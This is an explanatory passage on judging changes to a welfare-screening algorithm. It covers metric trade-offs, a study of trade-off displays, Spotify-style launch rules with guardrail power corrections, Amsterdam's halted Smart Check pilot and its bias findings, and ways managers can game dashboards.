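| Original | €9,000 | 10 | 30 |
| Money doubled | €9,900 | 14 | 29 |
| Hours doubled | €8,820 | 7 | 28 |
| Both doubled | €9,720 | 11 | 27 |

A single score might be the money recovered minus a fixed amount for each eligible person who withdraws. If that amount is €200, doubling the weight on money raises the score by €100. If it is €250, the score falls by €100. A director who sees only the score won't know that this amount determines whether it rises or falls. Schultzberg and colleagues add that a company needs long research and broad agreement to design such a score, and that a complicated formula can make the results hard for people to understand.

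A dashboard lists the metrics separately, and the reader has to weigh them. The office's monthly dashboard doesn't include withdrawals, so the doubled weight would look like a clear success. Even a fuller dashboard would describe only the version in use.

A chart with money on one axis and withdrawals on the other can show the alternatives, with each version as a point. The director can see that doubling both weights should recover €720 more than the original weights, with one more withdrawal. On these two metrics, the original weights are never the best choice, whatever amount she counts against each withdrawal. If that amount is below €60, doubling the weight on money is best. Between €60 and €225, doubling both weights is best, and above €225, doubling only the weight on hours is best. But a flat chart has room for only two metrics, so this one leaves out the drop in errors found from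 30 to 27.

An individual case shows how a change affects a person. Suppose an applicant with three jobs has a 15% chance of an error, an expected recovery of €100 and a form that takes three hours to check. His priority is 0.15 + 0.10 − 0.15 = 0.10 with the original weights and 0.20 with the doubled weight on money. If the hundredth-highest priority is 0.12 before the change and 0.16 after it, the office checks his form only after the change. He then has to collect payslips from three employers while he waits for his money. One case can't show how many people are in his position, and whoever picks it can influence the decision. The office could reduce that influence by choosing five people at random from those whose treatment changes.

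### An experiment with trade-off displays

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Designers in the Loop*, tested whether a display helps people understand trade-offs between metrics. They built models that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Some wrongly flag fewer people as likely to reoffend but miss more who do, and some make more errors overall but spread them more evenly between groups. In their data, cutting the gap in errors between Black and White defendants from 158 to 21 raised total errors from 1,253 to 1,651, or about three more errors for each one removed from the gap.

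The researchers analysed answers from 286 crowd workers, whom they had randomly assigned to three groups. One group moved sliders and saw the results as coloured dots in four boxes, one for each kind of right or wrong prediction. Another used the same sliders but read the results as text. The third saw no display.

| Group | People | Correct answers about trade-offs |
|---|---|---|
| No display | 107 | 36.7% |
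| Dots | 93 | 55.8% |
| Text | 86 | 65.6% |

Participants did better with either display than with none, and the difference between dots and text could be due to chance. The result is based on only two multiple-choice questions. It also doesn't show that the sliders mattered, because the comparison group got no information about the models. A printed page might have helped as much.

The three groups rated their own understanding about equally, although their scores differed greatly. The director's feeling that she understands a chart is therefore weak evidence that she does. To check, her staff could ask her what she would have to give up to get ten fewer withdrawals.

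People who understood the trade-off still disagreed about which model to choose. Choosing between fewer errors and a smaller gap between groups, 21.8% picked the model with the smallest gap, 16.8% picked the one with the fewest errors, and the rest picked models in between. Trust rose for some people and fell for others. About 47% of those who used a display changed how much they trusted the predictions, compared with 30% of those who only answered the questions. One participant lost trust after seeing that the settings could produce almost any result.

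Yu and colleagues also interviewed six criminal justice experts, who all identified the trade-offs correctly. One said that the display could make a trade-off clear but couldn't help with the normative question. The study did not test designers, although its title mentions them.

People can also understand a number and not act on it. In Dane County, judges who saw a defendant's risk score decided much as they did without it.

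### A rule for launching a change

A launch rule states before a trial which results will lead to which decision. Spotify's basic rule, as Schultzberg and colleagues describe it, is to launch a change only if at least one success metric is significantly better and every guardrail metric is significantly within its limit.

Requiring a guardrail to be "significantly within its limit" puts the burden of proof on the people who want the change. If the office required only that no guardrail had become significantly worse, it could get almost anything approved by running a trial too short to detect harm. Spotify's rule would require the whole range for the added delay to be below the two-day limit. The range runs from 1.4 to 4.6 days, so the director can't launch the doubled weight, however much money it recovers. The rule blocks the launch even though she hasn't proved that the delay exceeds two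 days.

Each added guardrail makes the rule harder to pass, even for harmless changes. A guardrail test with 80% power confirms that a harmless change is within the limit four times out of five. If the office has five independent guardrails, a harmless change passes all of them with a probability of 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the office would reject about two harmless changes in three.

The remedy is to give each test more power. Let β be the acceptable chance of rejecting a good change, and G the number of guardrails. The change must meet G + 1 conditions, one for each guardrail and one for the success metrics. If a good change has at most a β / (G + 1) chance of failing each condition, its chance of failing any of them is at most β. Each test therefore needs a power of 1 − β / (G + 1).

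| Guardrails | Chance that all pass with 80% power each, if independent | Power each test needs for 80% overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 90% |
| 2 | 64% | 93.3% |
| 5 | 33% | 96.7% |
| 10 | 11% | 98.2% |

With a 5% chance of wrongly passing a guardrail, raising the power from 80% to 96.7% takes almost twice as many applications. The formula also works when metrics move together, but then it overestimates how many applications the office needs.

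False successes call for a different correction. If the office tests eight success metrics at the 5% level and the change affects none of them, it has a 34% chance of at least one false success when the tests are independent. It can keep that chance to at most 5% by dividing the 5% by the number of success metrics. It shouldn't count guardrails in that number, because an extra guardrail can only block a launch. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives the example of two success metrics and ten guardrails. The right level for each success metric is 2.5%. Dividing by all twelve gives about 0.4%, which makes real improvements harder to detect without making the launch decision any safer. A decision to abort a trial because of harm is different, since every metric adds another chance of a false alarm.

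Spotify's full rule also requires that no metric be significantly worse and that the experiment pass every test of its quality. Suppose the office assigns 1,000 applications to two groups by coin toss and ends up with 560 and 440. Chance would almost never produce such a split, so something has probably gone wrong with the assignment, and the office shouldn't trust the other results. A change can also meet a guardrail and still fail the full rule. If a long trial showed that a change adds one day of delay, give or take half a day, the change would be within the two-day limit but would fail because the delay is significantly worse.

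Schultzberg applied the basic rule to 1,296 Spotify experiments, which contained 1,840 comparisons between a change and the existing version. The median experiment had two success metrics and four guardrails. Under the rule, 23.1% of the changes would have launched, or 32.3% without the correction for multiple success metrics. These figures measure how strict the rule is, but not whether the changes that passed it were good for users. Some experiments had only guardrails, because the team had already decided to launch and wanted to check for harm.

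People also have to choose the rule's guardrails. Withdrawals aren't a guardrail in the benefits office, so a change that caused 20 more of them could pass. If the director wants the rule to protect eligible people who give up, she has to set a limit on withdrawals before the next trial.

### Amsterdam's decision on Smart Check

Amsterdam had to make such a decision about Smart Check, its system for screening welfare applications. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city began designing it in 2019. More than half of the city's investigations of applications found no wrongdoing. The city wanted to investigate fewer applications and find wrongdoing in a larger share of those it investigated. It projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

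To judge fairness, the city compared the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. It reasoned that a needless investigation harms people, so groups should bear that burden equally. According to Lighthouse Reports, the first model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. Among applicants with nothing to investigate, it flagged 43.9% of the non-Dutch and 25.9% of the Dutch. The gap was smaller on the city's metric because only about 40% of the non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate, compared with 53% of the Dutch.

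The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and staff reinvestigated the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The city also measured its caseworkers' bias and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, while the model was more likely to wrongly flag men and non-Dutch applicants.

To correct the model, the city changed the weights of its training cases. It gave more weight to past applications from people with a Western nationality that had deserved investigation, and to those from people with a non-Western nationality that had not. It gave the other applications less weight. The gap by nationality almost disappeared. But the first model had also wrongly flagged parents more often than other people, and that gap grew after the correction. The city did not notice, because its bias analysis didn't cover whether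 applicants had children.

The Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes benefit recipients, whom the system would screen, and their advocates, first heard of the plan in autumn 2021. Its comments led the city to drop several inputs, including age. In March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment, which it said affected citizens' fundamental rights. It also called the algorithm disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, credits the council with valuable input on the system's design and use.

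Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected instead that correcting for nationality could still leave the model unfair to women with a migration background, or to those of them in certain postcodes, and that such biases would be hard to detect.

The city went ahead with the project. In internal tests, the corrected model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. In its Algorithm Register entry, the city told the public that the model treated groups more equally than the existing procedure on almost all sensitive characteristics. Elected council members learned of the project only in March 2023, shortly before the pilot.

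According to the Pulitzer Center, the model screened nearly 1,600 real applications during the pilot. It flagged more people than caseworkers had. It was also 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

Some of this could be chance. If the model wrongly flagged about one applicant in six, as in the earlier test, and half of the applicants were women, a 22% gap would be less than twice its typical chance error. This fits the city's finding that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not definitely rule out discrimination, and he wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model.

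In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed the algorithm was heavily biased. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says the city shelved the whole project in autumn 2024. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a consulting firm.

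Under a launch rule like Spotify's, the city was right to stop even if the bias was partly due to chance, because it had not shown that the gaps between groups were within an acceptable limit. The metrics showed that the first model was biased against people with a non-Western nationality, and that a correction that worked on old applications did not ensure equal treatment of new ones.

They did not settle whether the model was better than caseworkers, and the city and the journalists disagree about this. It isn't even clear whether caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot, as Pulitzer Center reports, or the model had fully replaced them, as Lighthouse Reports says. If the city had randomly assigned half of the applications to caseworkers, it would have had a clear baseline.

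The Participation Council objected to profiling applicants at all when so few commit fraud, and better data would not have answered that objection. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, researcher Hilde Weerts says that people can only really identify discrimination after it has occurred. A city may therefore have to expose people to the risk of discrimination to find out whether a system discriminates, and it cannot use a metric to decide whether doing so is acceptable.

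When the city stopped the project, it went back to relying on caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, points out that this was also a decision. The city has promised a report on its caseworkers' biases but has postponed it several times.

Amsterdam has not given up algorithms. In a letter of October 2023, the Municipality of Amsterdam (2023) said that doing without them was neither possible nor desirable. According to the Algorithm Register's entry *Discharge advice tool*, the city has used an algorithm since July 2025 to identify requests for tax relief that qualify, and staff make the final decision. This tool's flags speed up help, so they pose less risk to residents than flags that start an investigation.

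### When managers optimise what they see

If the council judges the director by her dashboard, she has a reason to improve its numbers in the easiest way. For example, her caseworkers could reduce the dashboard's average number of days to a decision by closing files with missing documents after two weeks instead of four. The average would fall without any change to the model, but more eligible people would lose their claims.

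Managers may also favour whatever they can measure soonest. *ForTune* (2024) says each Spotify team has its own metrics, some of which compete, and typically optimises one or two of them in an experiment. One team may want more paying subscribers while another wants people to stay longer. Historically, longer-term business metrics got less emphasis than short-term engagement, which is easier to measure. In the benefits office, money recovered is likewise easier to measure than debts from missed errors.

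A manager can also game a launch rule by choosing the limits after seeing the results, or by comparing each new version only with the one before it, which lets small delays add up unnoticed. The office should write down its metrics and limits before each trial, and measure delay against a fixed baseline.

Rotating the displayed metrics makes it harder for staff to concentrate on a few of them. The council's auditors could collect every metric each month but publish three chosen at random each quarter, so that staff don't know which ones will count. Collecting them all also preserves the records the office needs for comparisons over time. But the council might miss a jump in withdrawals in a quarter when that metric isn't displayed, so guardrail metrics should always be visible.

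Held-out metrics give stronger protection, as long as the director doesn't see them while making changes. Once she knows that withdrawals have risen and tries to reduce them, the auditors need a second measure of withdrawals.

Qualitative reports can reveal tactics that no metric covers. If an interviewer from outside the office spoke to ten people each quarter, chosen at random from those the office had checked and those who gave up, the interviewer would probably hear about files closed after two weeks. The interviewer has to choose the people, because a director could pick the satisfied ones.

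People's reports can also become a new metric. A document from the Municipality of Amsterdam proposes an annual indicator of whether residents on welfare feel the city treats them with respect, to be reported to the city council alongside customer satisfaction. This would separately measure a consideration that the Smart Check tests left out. But the indicator would cover only people who receive welfare, so it would miss anyone who gave up during a check.
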